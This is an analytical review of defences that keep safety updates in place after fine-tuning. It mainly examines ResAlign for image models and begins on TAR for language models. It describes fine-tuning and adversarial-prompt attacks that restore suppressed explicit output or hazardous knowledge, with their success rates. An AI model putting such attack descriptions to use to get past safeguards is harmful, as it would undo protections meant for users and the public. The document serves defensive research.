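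The derivation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, comes from *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a version of MAML called iMAML. Rajeswaran and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the fine-tuned weights dependent on the starting weights, however long training lasts. In ordinary MAML, this dependence weakens as the number of steps grows, until there is hardly any gradient left to learn from.

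iMAML and ResAlign differ in where the penalty appears. In iMAML the inner loop really does minimise the penalised loss, so the formula is exact up to the accuracy of the solution. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient stays small if the inner loop gets close enough to the true minimum. A defender cannot make users add a penalty to their training, so ResAlign's simulated users train on their ordinary loss. The penalty appears only afterwards, in the calculation of the hypergradient. This makes the simulation more realistic, but the weights it produces need not satisfy the equation in step 1, and the error guarantee for iMAML doesn't carry over.

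### Solving for the hypergradient

Inverting I + γH is out of the question for a matrix of that size, so ResAlign solves the equation by Richardson iteration, a method that Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1911. It starts from x₀ = 0 and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = g − γH xₖ

Each repetition needs one Hessian-vector product. If the sequence converges, its limit is the solution, since x = g − γHx is the same equation rearranged. ResAlign stops after five repetitions.

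Suppose a model has a single weight, the harm gradient g is 1, the proximity coefficient is 1, and the curvature of the user's loss is 0.5. The exact answer to the penalised problem is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.667. The iterations give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, each with half the error of the one before. The first value is g, the same as the first-order approximation, and the later iterations correct it for the curvature of the user's loss.

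With a curvature of 1.5, the exact answer is 0.4, but the iterations give 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and 3.4375. Each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign, so more iterations make the estimate worse. The table shows the same calculation for other curvatures.

| Curvature of the user's loss | Exact answer | After five iterations | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
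| −0.5 | 2.000 | 1.938 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.837 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 3.438 | 1 |

The iterations converge only if γ times the curvature lies between −1 and 1. Near either end of that range, five iterations are too few, as the row for 0.9 shows. A real network has a separate curvature in each of many independent directions. The condition must hold in every direction in which the harm gradient has a component, and a single direction with high curvature can dominate the estimate.

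In Li and colleagues' experiments, the iteration converged within a few steps. They also clip gradients, capping the size of each update, to keep training stable. Clipping would limit the damage from an estimate like 3.4375, but if the excess came from one steep direction, the clipped update would still point mostly in that direction.

The restriction comes from the solver, not the penalised problem. Richardson's method has a relaxation factor that scales each correction, and Li and colleagues set it to 1. With a factor of 0.5, the iterations would also converge for a curvature of 1.5. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which also works for steep directions as long as no direction has a curvature below −1/γ.

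The condition may also explain why Li and colleagues found that results were stable for γ up to about 1 and less stable above that. They attribute the difference to greater variance in the estimate, but a larger γ also lowers the curvature at which the iterations start to diverge. At γ = 4, the iterations diverge for any curvature above 0.25.

### One round of training

With a way to compute the hypergradient, the rest of the algorithm is short. Each round of the outer loop has five steps:

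1. Compute the gradient of the present harm, weighted by 1 − β, and of the utility term, weighted by α.
2. Draw a set of pictures and a configuration from the pool, and fine-tune a copy of the current model with them.
3. Compute the hypergradient from the fine-tuned copy, then discard the copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are J hypergradients (here J is a number of samples, not the Jacobian), average them, and multiply the average by β.
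5. Add this to the gradient from step 1 and take one step on the original weights, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Li and colleagues tried one, three and five simulated users per round. Each extra user added about seven or eight minutes to the total training time. Their main run seems to have used three, since its training time of 58 minutes matches the time they report for three users.

| Part of the configuration | Choices in the pool |
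|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ |
| Number of steps | 5, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Loss | Standard denoising loss, or the same with DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss |
| Method | Full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA |
| Optimiser | SGD or Adam |

These choices allow 96 combinations. Li and colleagues left out some that made training unstable, such as a high learning rate with many steps. This removes the simulated users who would change the model most, but a real user who wants a strong likeness might well choose such settings.

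The simulated users train on data from a set of 100 prompts with generated images. The prompts are drawn at random from a larger collection that combines DiffusionDB, NSFW-56k (a collection of unsafe prompts), and the harmful training set itself. Some simulated users therefore train on the same content that the harm term is meant to suppress, which affects the explanation of ResAlign's results on contaminated data.

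The hypergradient formula depends on the final weights, the two losses and γ, but not on the method that produced those weights. If LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning reached the same weights with the same loss, ResAlign would compute the same hypergradient for both, even though their true Jacobians differ. Full-parameter fine-tuning can undo a small change to the starting weights in any direction that affects the loss, while a rank-4 LoRA update can undo only a small part of most such changes. Including both methods in the pool therefore changes the weights at which ResAlign measures harm and curvature, but not how it models the effect of fine-tuning on a change to the starting weights.

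Training fits on one A100 GPU, using about 25 GB of memory on average and briefly 56 GB during the Hessian-vector products. Li and colleagues measured 14 minutes for ESD, 210 for AdvUnlearn and 725 for Meta-Unlearning on the same task, so ResAlign takes little compute for a method that simulates fine-tuning.

### How much the better gradient helps

In early trials, Li and colleagues compared their estimate with the first-order approximation. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the model trained with their estimate had an IP of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the model trained with the first-order approximation. Training took about 58 minutes with their estimate and about 50 with the approximation.

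The gain was much smaller in their later experiment with a single fixed setup, where the estimate lowered the IP by only about a fifth. A good gradient may matter mainly when the simulated users vary, but the two experiments used different test data, so the comparison is rough.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to a more accurate estimate of the hypergradient. A rough calculation gives reason to doubt this, at least for the simulated users who train with SGD. In step 1 of the derivation, the weights move by γ times the final gradient. A user who takes T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves them by ηT times the average gradient. The two agree when γ is roughly ηT, which is at most 10⁻⁴ × 30, or 0.003, in the pool. ResAlign sets γ to 1, more than 300 times that maximum.

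For a loss with a curvature of 0.5, 30 such steps leave 99.85% of a nudge in place. The first-order approximation gives 100% and ResAlign's formula gives 67%, so the first-order approximation, though cruder, is nearly exact here. The curvature would have to be around 100 for these users to remove a quarter of the nudge. At that curvature, five Richardson iterations with γ = 1 give a factor of about a hundred million.

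Adam may behave differently because it divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. When gradients are small, it therefore moves the weights much further than SGD does at the same learning rate. A coefficient near 1 could suit Adam users better, though no single value can suit both Adam and SGD users.

None of this undermines the lower IP. The correction shrinks the update in directions where the user's loss curves gently upward and enlarges it where the loss curves downward, which may be a good training signal even if it poorly estimates the true hypergradient. Li and colleagues concede that the Moreau envelope is only an approximation and point to its results after long fine-tuning and at many learning rates. These results show that the finished model is resilient, but not that the estimate is accurate. Its accuracy could be checked directly by unrolling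 three steps exactly, which one GPU can do, and comparing the result with the estimate.

### Is the protected model in a flat region?

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why the third term of the objective works. Their Proposition 1 treats fine-tuning as a small random change ξ to the weights. For a small change, the harm loss changes by approximately

L_harm(θ + ξ) − L_harm(θ) ≈ ∇L_harm(θ) · ξ + ½ ξᵀ H_harm ξ

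where H_harm is the Hessian of the harm loss. The proposition then makes two assumptions about ξ. Its average is zero, so the first term disappears when one averages over many fine-tuning runs. It is also isotropic, meaning that its spread is the same in every direction and its components are uncorrelated. With σ as the typical size of the change and d as the number of weights, the average regained harm becomes

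(σ² / 2d) · Tr(H_harm)

The trace Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the curvatures in all independent directions. On this account, the third term steers training toward weights where the harm loss has a small trace. Li and colleagues interpret this as a flat region, where small changes to the weights change the harm very little. They suggest that earlier unlearning methods end up in a narrow valley because ordinary optimisers tend to find such places, and that even harmless fine-tuning then pushes the model up the steep sides.

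The zero-average assumption is the weakest part. A user's training follows the gradient of the user's own loss, so it moves the weights in a particular direction. One step changes the harm loss by about −η ∇L_FT · ∇L_harm, which depends on how the two gradients align. This change would still vanish if the harm gradient were zero at the released weights, but nothing guarantees that it is. Ordinary unlearning stops where the gradients of the harm and utility terms cancel, with ∇L_harm = −α∇R. The harm loss still has a slope there, so a training step in the wrong direction raises it immediately.

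The clearest case is users with harmful data, who lower the same denoising loss that the defender raised. Their gradient is therefore roughly −∇L_harm, and one step raises the harm loss by about η‖∇L_harm‖². This increase is always positive, so averaging over users does not cancel it.

Li and colleagues use Proposition 1 to explain why ResAlign partly resists contaminated data. They reason that the harm gradient would be small in most directions in a flat region, where the Hessian is small. But a small Hessian means only that the gradient changes little from place to place. The gradient itself can still be large, as on a steep plane, where the Hessian is zero everywhere.

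The objective suggests a better explanation. For simulated users who train on unsafe pictures, the regained-harm term includes η‖∇L_harm‖², which training can reduce only by shrinking the harm gradient. For those who train on harmless pictures, the term includes the product of the gradients on harmless and harmful pictures, which Meta-Unlearning also pushes below zero. This explanation assumes that steps are small, but not that their directions are random. It also implies that the protection depends on which pictures the simulated users trained on.

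The isotropy assumption also fails, most obviously for LoRA's low-rank changes. Even if the trace were the right quantity, a small trace wouldn't guarantee flatness, because positive and negative curvatures cancel in the sum. Suppose one model has harm curvatures of 4 and −4 in two directions and another has 0.2 in both. The first has a trace of 0 and the second 0.4, so the first is better according to Proposition 1. But if a user moves the weights by 0.5 in the worst direction, the harm loss rises by 0.5 for the first model and 0.025 for the second.

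Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that the trace is a sum, so it can stay small even if some curvatures are strongly positive or negative. They also accept that the proposition becomes less accurate when the weights move a long way or the changes are not well behaved statistically, and call it a "qualitative, approximate explanation". They defend the assumption of small changes on the grounds that users of diffusion models normally choose low learning rates and moderate numbers of steps. They defend isotropy on the grounds that the pool varies the data and the configuration, so the changes point in many directions. They expect the trace to be less of a problem because the harm gradients should be relatively small, at least along the directions that the simulated users took.

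The last reply drops most of the original explanation. If the model is safe along the directions in which the simulated users' training moves the weights, a new user is protected to the extent that their training moves the weights in similar directions. General flatness would protect every user whose training moves the weights about as far, in any direction.

One version of ResAlign was trained only against full-parameter fine-tuning, and another only against LoRA. Each resisted the method it was trained against better than the other method, which fits the narrower explanation better. If LoRA simply moved the weights further, both versions should have done worse against LoRA.

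A more careful analysis would use the actual direction of the update. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which training a model to forget memorised material also erodes its safety. Its expansion keeps the first-order term and measures curvature only along the direction d in which the weights move, as dᵀHd. The rise in the safety loss follows only if the first-order term is small and the curvature along d is positive, and one can check both conditions. The paper also warns against using its result to predict how far safety falls in a large collapse. The same limit applies to Proposition 1, since the rebounds after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB were large.

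To test whether a user could force the ResAlign model out of the safe region, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it with an extra loss term that rewards moving away from the starting weights. The IP was about 0.029 on DreamBench++, against 0.019 after ordinary fine-tuning, and about 0.052 on DiffusionDB, against 0.069. The attack therefore had little effect. The protection may extend beyond a small neighbourhood of the starting weights, or the extra term may not have moved the weights very far. Li and colleagues do not report the distance, so either explanation is possible.

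The flatness explanation can also be tested directly. Li and colleagues mention Hutchinson's estimator, which approximates the trace of a Hessian from its products with random vectors, and they rightly say that training against this estimate would take a lot of compute. Measuring the trace once on a finished model would take far less, because it needs only the kind of Hessian-vector product that ResAlign already computes in every round. Comparing ESD, AdvUnlearn and ResAlign would show whether ResAlign's weights have a smaller trace, and measuring curvature along the directions of real fine-tuning runs would show whether the trace matters.

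## ResAlign: does protection carry over to unseen methods and datasets?

ResAlign's practical value depends on how well it works for users whom its pool did not include. Li and colleagues tested it with fine-tuning methods, datasets and settings from outside the pool. They also removed parts of ResAlign to see which ones the protection depends on.

### The main comparison

The main test is the same one that showed the rebound in AdvUnlearn and ESD. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's parameters for 200 steps on DiffusionDB or DreamBench++, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and measured the IP on the 931 I2P prompts. They averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

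They also measured an unsafe score and FID. The unsafe score is the share of images that a second classifier flags when the model receives 200 prompts from another collection. FID compares generated images of everyday scenes with real photographs, and a lower value means a closer match.

The comparison includes several methods not yet discussed. SafeGen trains a model to turn explicit images into mosaics. LCFDSD, which has two variants, defends against harmful fine-tuning by trying to separate harmless from harmful images in the model's internal representation. RACE, Receler and RECE are unlearning methods designed only to make a model safe at release. A dash in the table means Li and colleagues give no figure.

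| Method | IP before fine-tuning | IP after DreamBench++ | IP after DiffusionDB | Unsafe score after DiffusionDB | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.360 | – | – | – | 16.9 |
| SafeGen | 0.120 | 0.315 | 0.334 | 0.133 | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.298 | 0.123 | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 0.112 | 31.7 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 0.079 | 0.224 | 0.247 | 0.095 | 47.2 |
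| ESD | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.082 | 16.9 |
| RACE | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Receler | 0.063 | 0.142 | 0.183 | – | – |
| Meta-Unlearning | – | 0.113 | 0.152 | – | – |
| IMMA | – | 0.075 | 0.132 | – | – |
| RECE | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.116 | – | – |
| ResAlign | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 18.2 |

ResAlign had the lowest IP in every column. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the detector flagged about 64 of ResAlign's 931 images, compared with about 108 for RECE and 206 for ESD. Before fine-tuning, it had flagged only one or two of ResAlign's.

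Part of this lead comes from ResAlign's low starting point. On DiffusionDB, its IP rose by 0.067, nearly as much as RECE's 0.073. The difference was clearer on DreamBench++, where ResAlign's IP rose by 0.017 and RECE's by 0.031. The final level matters to someone using the model, so a low start is an advantage. But if resilience means a small rebound, ResAlign's advantage over RECE is convincing only on DreamBench++.

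RECE also did as well as IMMA on DreamBench++ and slightly better on DiffusionDB, even though, unlike IMMA, it doesn't simulate a user. Li and colleagues mention RECE only in an appendix, where they write that it rebounds noticeably like the other methods. It did rebound noticeably, but less than half as much as ESD on both datasets.

Independent evidence also favours RECE. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned eleven unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on harmless data and scored how much each one's harmfulness changed. A score of 0.5 means no change, and higher is safer. After full-parameter fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs, RECE scored 0.980, the best of the eleven, while AdvUnlearn scored 0.159. *SPQR* cites ResAlign but does not test it. These results suggest that RECE is a harder baseline for ResAlign to beat than the methods in Li and colleagues'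 main table.

After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, ResAlign's unsafe score was only slightly lower than ESD's, at 0.055 against 0.082. These scores correspond to 33 and 49 flagged images out of 600 over the three runs. The gap was much wider on DreamBench++, at 0.005 against 0.047. The two classifiers apparently give different estimates of how much harm returned after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

Li and colleagues also released two models with their code, each from a single training run, one tuned for higher safety and the other for higher utility. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, these models had unsafe scores of 0.010 and 0.015, far below the 0.055 in the paper. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. If it is due to chance variation between training runs, a developer who trains ResAlign once could get a model several times less safe than another run would produce.

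### New methods, new data and new settings

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned ResAlign using four common methods for personalising image models. The table gives the IP and a likeness score, which measures how closely the generated images resemble the user's pictures. In each cell the original model comes first and ResAlign second.

| Method and data | Was the method in the pool? | IP afterwards | Likeness (DINO) |
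|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on Pokémon pictures | Yes | 0.327 / 0.003 | 0.45 / 0.43 |
| DreamBooth on five pictures of a dog | Nearly | 0.365 / 0.002 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Custom Diffusion on 50 paintings from ArtBench | No | 0.342 / 0.001 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| SVDiff on faces from VGGFace2-HQ | No | 0.324 / 0.005 | 0.57 / 0.55 |

Both the two new fine-tuning methods and the two familiar ones brought back almost no harmful content. ResAlign also learned the new subjects nearly as well as the original model did. The gap was largest on faces, where a second measure of similarity to the user's pictures fell from 0.611 to 0.583.

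These results are hard to interpret because the only comparison is with the original model, which had no safety update to lose. Li and colleagues do not report results for ESD or RECE on the same four tests, and the tests may have been easy. ResAlign's IP was lower in all four than after the main test on DreamBench++, even though the main test used a method from the pool. In Gao and colleagues' tests of Meta-Unlearning, one variant of ESD rebounded very little after fine-tuning on animals and household objects. An ordinary unlearned model might therefore have passed some of these tests too. The results show that ResAlign is safe for some popular kinds of personalisation, but not how much of that safety comes from simulating fine-tuning.

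The main test is more informative about new data because it compares ResAlign with other methods. DreamBench++ was an entirely new source, while the pool already contained other prompts from DiffusionDB. Even so, ResAlign's IP was lower after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ (0.019) than on DiffusionDB (0.069). It was also 89% lower than ESD's on DreamBench++ but only 69% lower on DiffusionDB. So ResAlign's protection carried over well to DreamBench++, and DiffusionDB must be difficult for some reason other than novelty, most likely the suggestive pictures it may contain.

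Li and colleagues tested new settings by fine-tuning with LoRA at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, ten times the highest rate in the pool. The IP stayed at or below 0.018 on DreamBench++ and between 0.043 and 0.069 on DiffusionDB. A schedule that started at 5 × 10⁻³ and gradually lowered the rate gave 0.011 and 0.059, respectively. AdamW, an optimiser not in the pool, gave 0.003 and 0.048. In a separate test, the IP stayed low for up to 500 steps, although no simulated user had trained for more than 30.

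Two features of the LoRA results call for caution. First, the learning rate made little difference. A LoRA addition starts at zero, so 200 steps at the lowest rate should leave the model close to its released state, with an IP near 0.001. On DiffusionDB the IP was 0.044, and Li and colleagues don't comment on this.

The other concerns the figures for the Adam optimiser, 0.0014 on DreamBench++ and 0.0687 on DiffusionDB. To the fourth decimal place, these match ResAlign's IP in the main comparison before any fine-tuning and after full-parameter fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, respectively. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The results for new settings therefore deserve less weight than those of the main test.

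### Does variety of data matter more than variety of methods?

ResAlign varies both the simulated users' pictures and their training configurations, including the fine-tuning method. A developer deciding what to put in the pool needs to know which of the two matters more for unseen setups. Li and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to this.

The first is the experiment in which they built ResAlign up one component at a time and fine-tuned each version on DreamBench++.

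| Version | IP after fine-tuning | Reduction from the version above | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three components | 0.227 | – | 18.2 |
| With the hypergradient estimate | 0.183 | 19% | 18.1 |
| With varied data as well | 0.032 | 82% | 18.4 |
| With varied configurations as well | 0.019 | 42% | 18.2 |

FID hardly changed, so the large gain from varied data did not come from a general loss of image quality, at least on everyday scenes. The gain also didn't require many images, since the simulated users in ResAlign's normal training draw on only 100 prompts and their images. Any developer with the resources to simulate fine-tuning could include this much variety.

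The experiment may still overstate the importance of data. Li and colleagues added varied data before varied configurations and never tried the reverse order. If both kinds of variety prevent some of the same overfitting, the gain measured for the one added first includes that shared benefit. The test also favors data variety, because it combines a new dataset with full-parameter fine-tuning, which the pool already covered. Varied configurations would help more if the test used a new method.

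It is also unclear which fixed data the versions without data variety used. The full collection includes unsafe pictures, and simulated users who train on those give the defender a particularly useful signal. If the fixed data contained few or no unsafe pictures, some of the 82% may come from adding them rather than from variety. Repeating the experiment with a varied but entirely harmless collection would separate the two effects.

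The second experiment compares versions trained against full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA or both. Li and colleagues also tested these versions with two methods not used to train any of them, SVDiff and LyCORIS (a family of LoRA variants).

| Simulated methods | IP after full-parameter | IP after LoRA | IP after LyCORIS | IP after SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter only | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
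| LoRA only | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

Training ResAlign against both full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA lowered the IP for both unseen methods. The IP was 22% lower for LyCORIS and 16% lower for SVDiff than with the better of the two single-method versions. It rose slightly for the methods used in training, by 0.002 for full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.006 for LoRA. A small increase is to be expected, since ResAlign has to divide its training between the two methods.

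These gains are modest, at about 14 of 931 images for LyCORIS and 7 for SVDiff. Li and colleagues also trained ResAlign with different values of β, the weight on harm after fine-tuning, and the results give some idea of how much the IP varies by chance. As β rose from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the IP after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB went from 0.096 to 0.069, then up to 0.083 and down to 0.061. A real effect of β would probably be smoother, so differences of one or two hundredths between training runs may well be noise. The improvement on both unseen methods makes some transfer plausible, but its size is uncertain.

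Similarity between methods predicted transfer poorly. LyCORIS works much like LoRA, but training against LoRA alone protected against LyCORIS hardly better than training against full-parameter fine-tuning alone did. SVDiff has little in common with either, yet all three versions resisted it fairly well. SVDiff may disturb a safety update less than the other methods do. If so, ResAlign's low IP after SVDiff in the personalisation test is only weak evidence that its protection transfers to new methods.

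Simulating the method a user will choose helped much more than simulating a different one. Adding LoRA to a pool of full-parameter users lowered the IP after LoRA by 39%, and adding full-parameter users to a pool of LoRA users lowered the IP after full-parameter fine-tuning by 69%. A developer who knows which methods are popular should therefore include them rather than rely on transfer from related ones. The protection gained from varied data seems to carry over to new sources more readily, but the two experiments used different tests, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

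Li and colleagues began to expand the pool by adding LyCORIS, QLoRA, more settings for LoRA, and the losses of SVDiff and Custom Diffusion. They tested the resulting model on DiffusionDB with DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. The IP was 0.048, compared with 0.069 for the original pool. They call this result preliminary. The 0.069 matches the figure for full-parameter fine-tuning in the main test, so they may not have fine-tuned both models with DoRA. Even if they did, the larger pool contained several methods related to DoRA, so the test gives little evidence about methods of a different kind.

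Protection also improved with more simulated users per round. With one, three and five users, the IP after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was 0.092, 0.068 and 0.054. Going from three users to five cut the IP by 21%, nearly as much as the 26% cut from one to three, though Li and colleagues call the later gains only marginal. Since the IP was still falling at five users and extra users add little training time, simulating more than five may be an easy way to improve protection further. But more users per round also means more simulated fine-tuning in total, so one user per round with more rounds might bring the same improvement.

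Simulated users can't replace ordinary unlearning. When Li and colleagues trained only against harm after fine-tuning (β = 1), the model ended up about as unsafe as ESD on both datasets, with an IP of 0.241 after DiffusionDB. The hypergradient estimate may contribute to this failure, because at β = 1 the training signal against harm depends entirely on an approximation. At lower values, part of the signal comes from the gradient of present harm, which needs no such approximation. Simulated users still need substantial weight, since a β of 0.1 gave IPs of 0.094 and 0.181.

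### Other image models and other losses

Li and colleagues also applied ResAlign to four other image models and fine-tuned each one with LoRA. Two are official releases, and the other two, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion, are popular community models.

| When measured | IP of Stable Diffusion v2.0 | IP of SDXL | IP of AnythingXL | IP of PonyDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
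| After DreamBench++ | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| After DiffusionDB | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.067 |

The IP after fine-tuning stayed below 0.09 for all of these models, so the method is not limited to Stable Diffusion v1.4. But Li and colleagues don't report the models' IP before unlearning, which may have varied a good deal, so we can't tell how much ResAlign reduced it. They also don't report results for any other safety update on these models.

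Changing the harm loss made a larger difference than changing the model. Li and colleagues found that with ESD's milder loss in place of the usual one, IP rose from 0.061 to 0.082 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and to 0.118 after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. With the loss from CA, an older method that trains the model to draw a harmless substitute, IP rose from 0.123 to 0.161 and 0.167 on the same datasets.

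Li and colleagues conclude that ResAlign still reduces the rebound with these losses. For comparison, the original ESD model reached 0.166 and 0.221, but they fine-tuned it with full-parameter training and the combination with LoRA. In the experiment on simulated methods, the same model could have an IP two or three times as high under one of these methods as under the other, so the combination's lower figures may come partly from the change of method. For CA, they give no figures without ResAlign.

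With ESD's loss, ResAlign ended up about as safe as RECE, although RECE's result came from full-parameter fine-tuning. The very low figures in the main comparison therefore seem to depend on the harsher loss. That loss isn't enough by itself, since ResAlign without any of its three components still reached 0.227. Li and colleagues suggest that the losses of ESD and CA may be harder to optimise, and they encourage others to look for better ones. A loss that gave presentable pictures without raising the IP would make ResAlign much more useful to developers.

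### Harmful data and deliberate attacks

When Li and colleagues replaced harmless training pictures with explicit ones, ResAlign had a lower IP than the other methods at every level of contamination, but it still lost most of its protection when all the pictures were explicit. They give exact figures only for fine-tuning with an extra term that pushes the weights away from their starting point, and they describe the results as close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. With that term, the IP reached about 0.24 after 200 steps. The original model's IP was 0.360, so about two thirds of the harmful output had returned.

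Li and colleagues reply that ResAlign at least makes an attack take more effort. The comparison with other methods supports this, but they did not measure the extra effort, which would require counting the steps or pictures an attacker needs to bring the IP back to its original level with and without ResAlign. An IP of 0.24 after 200 steps suggests that the attacker would not need many more steps.

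Li and colleagues also tried an attack that moves gradually from harmless to explicit pictures, reasoning that this might restore access to suppressed content. They divided the usual 200 steps into four stages, with harmless pictures in the first two, milder explicit ones in the third and the full explicit set in the last. The IP rose substantially only in the last stage. They conclude that the gradual schedule achieves little without enough harmful data. This is reassuring for users whose collections contain a few unsuitable pictures, but a deliberate attacker can easily collect enough explicit ones.

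ResAlign makes much of the harmful content harder to reach, but the model can still produce some of it, even without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested ResAlign with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that requires the model's weights and uses its gradients to optimise prompts that bring back explicit images. The attack succeeded for 34% of prompts against ResAlign, compared with 83% against ESD and 25% against AdvUnlearn, which trains specifically against such prompts. Combining ResAlign with AdvUnlearn lowered the figure to 8%. Attack prompts that other researchers had prepared without access to the ResAlign model had success rates of only 0.5% and 1.5%.

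### What the protection costs in picture quality

ResAlign seems to do little harm to images of everyday scenes. Its FID was 18.2, compared with 16.9 for the original model, and a score for how well images match their captions fell from 31.2 to 31.0. But everyday scenes have little to do with nudity, so these results may not reflect the distortions ResAlign sometimes causes on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

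Li and colleagues call this over-rejection and argue that it isn't always bad, because some innocent prompts also lead to explicit images. This is a fair point about the prompts in I2P, most of which are not openly toxic, but it doesn't apply to a user who asks for an ordinary picture of a man and gets streaks.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect independently. They rewrote 200 prompts about nudity from I2P to remove the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man". A question-answering model then judged whether the generated images showed what the prompts described. They tested both released versions of ResAlign alongside other unlearning methods, all without fine-tuning, so their results concern only side effects.

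Both versions suppressed nudity for all 200 original prompts. On the rewritten prompts, the higher-utility version scored 11% below the original Stable Diffusion, and the higher-safety version scored 41% below. Their FIDs on everyday scenes were almost the same, 18.5 and 18.7, so that measure barely reflects a difference that a user who works mainly with pictures of people would notice.

The higher-utility version still compares well with other methods. The four other methods that suppressed nudity for every prompt lost at least 64% on the rewritten prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested whether the models could combine several objects, colours and positions in one image. On one large benchmark of this ability, the higher-utility version lost 3%, the higher-safety version lost 6% and ESD lost 11%.

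Damaged images can also distort the safety figures. A model that draws people badly will produce fewer images that a nudity detector recognises, whether or not it has unlearned anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors make mistakes but consider the comparison fair because they use the same detectors for every method. This holds only if the detectors are equally reliable on all the images, and they may well miss more nudity in streaked images than in clear ones. Alam and colleagues compared a similar pair of detectors with human judgements of 250 images. For nudity, the detectors missed 10% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones. A human check of ResAlign's images after fine-tuning would show how much detector errors affect its safety figures.

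Of ResAlign's two released versions, the higher-utility one can be roughly compared with RECE, because both lost about 12% in quality on the rewritten prompts. Li and colleagues report that, after the fine-tuning in the main test, this version had an IP of 0.048 on DreamBench++ and 0.079 on DiffusionDB, about a third lower than RECE's 0.074 and 0.116. The higher-safety version had even lower IPs, 0.017 and 0.041, but lost nearly four times as much quality on the rewritten prompts. The exact ratio between ResAlign's IP and RECE's at similar quality is uncertain, because the ResAlign figures come from single runs and the quality scores come from a different group. On this evidence, simulating varied users makes a model more resilient than a good conventional update does, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

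## TAR: training a language model against a set of fine-tuning attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a language model against a varied pool of simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper came out in August 2024, before ResAlign, and a corrected version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. TAR was the first large attempt of this kind for language models. It protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights, while the earlier MLAC had protected BERT-tiny, which has about four million. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is now old and small, and outside researchers have since tested TAR further, so the paper's results are best read as history.

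### The attacker and the measures

TAR protects models whose weights anyone can download. The attacker may change the weights in any way but has a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could pay for a significant fraction of the original pre-training, since they could simply train their own unsafe model. They also exclude attacks that use only prompts. Because the attacker acts deliberately, the defence should be judged by its worst result against any attack within the budget.

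Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to safety updates that remove hazardous knowledge and to updates that make the model refuse harmful requests. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that someone would need before acquiring the hazardous knowledge, so the test doesn't reveal anything dangerous. The undefended Llama model scored 70.5% on biosecurity, 47.8% on chemical security and 46.4% on cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%, so the biosecurity score was about twice as far above chance as the other two, meaning there was about twice as much knowledge to remove.

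They measured general ability with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and left out the subjects closest to the knowledge they were removing.

### Two stages of training

The first stage is an ordinary safety update that fine-tuning can easily undo. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assigned a fixed random vector to each token (a word or part of a word). They trained the model so that, when it reads hazardous text, its hidden state for each token (the numbers it computes internally) points in the direction of that token's vector. A standard language-modelling loss on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities.

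The second stage adds the two loops. The defender looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over the attacks in the pool. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw an attack from the pool and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the current model.
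2. At regular points along the way, compute the gradient of L_TR at the copy's weights, using hazardous text that the attacker did not train on.
3. Average these gradients and multiply by λ_TR, which was 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security.
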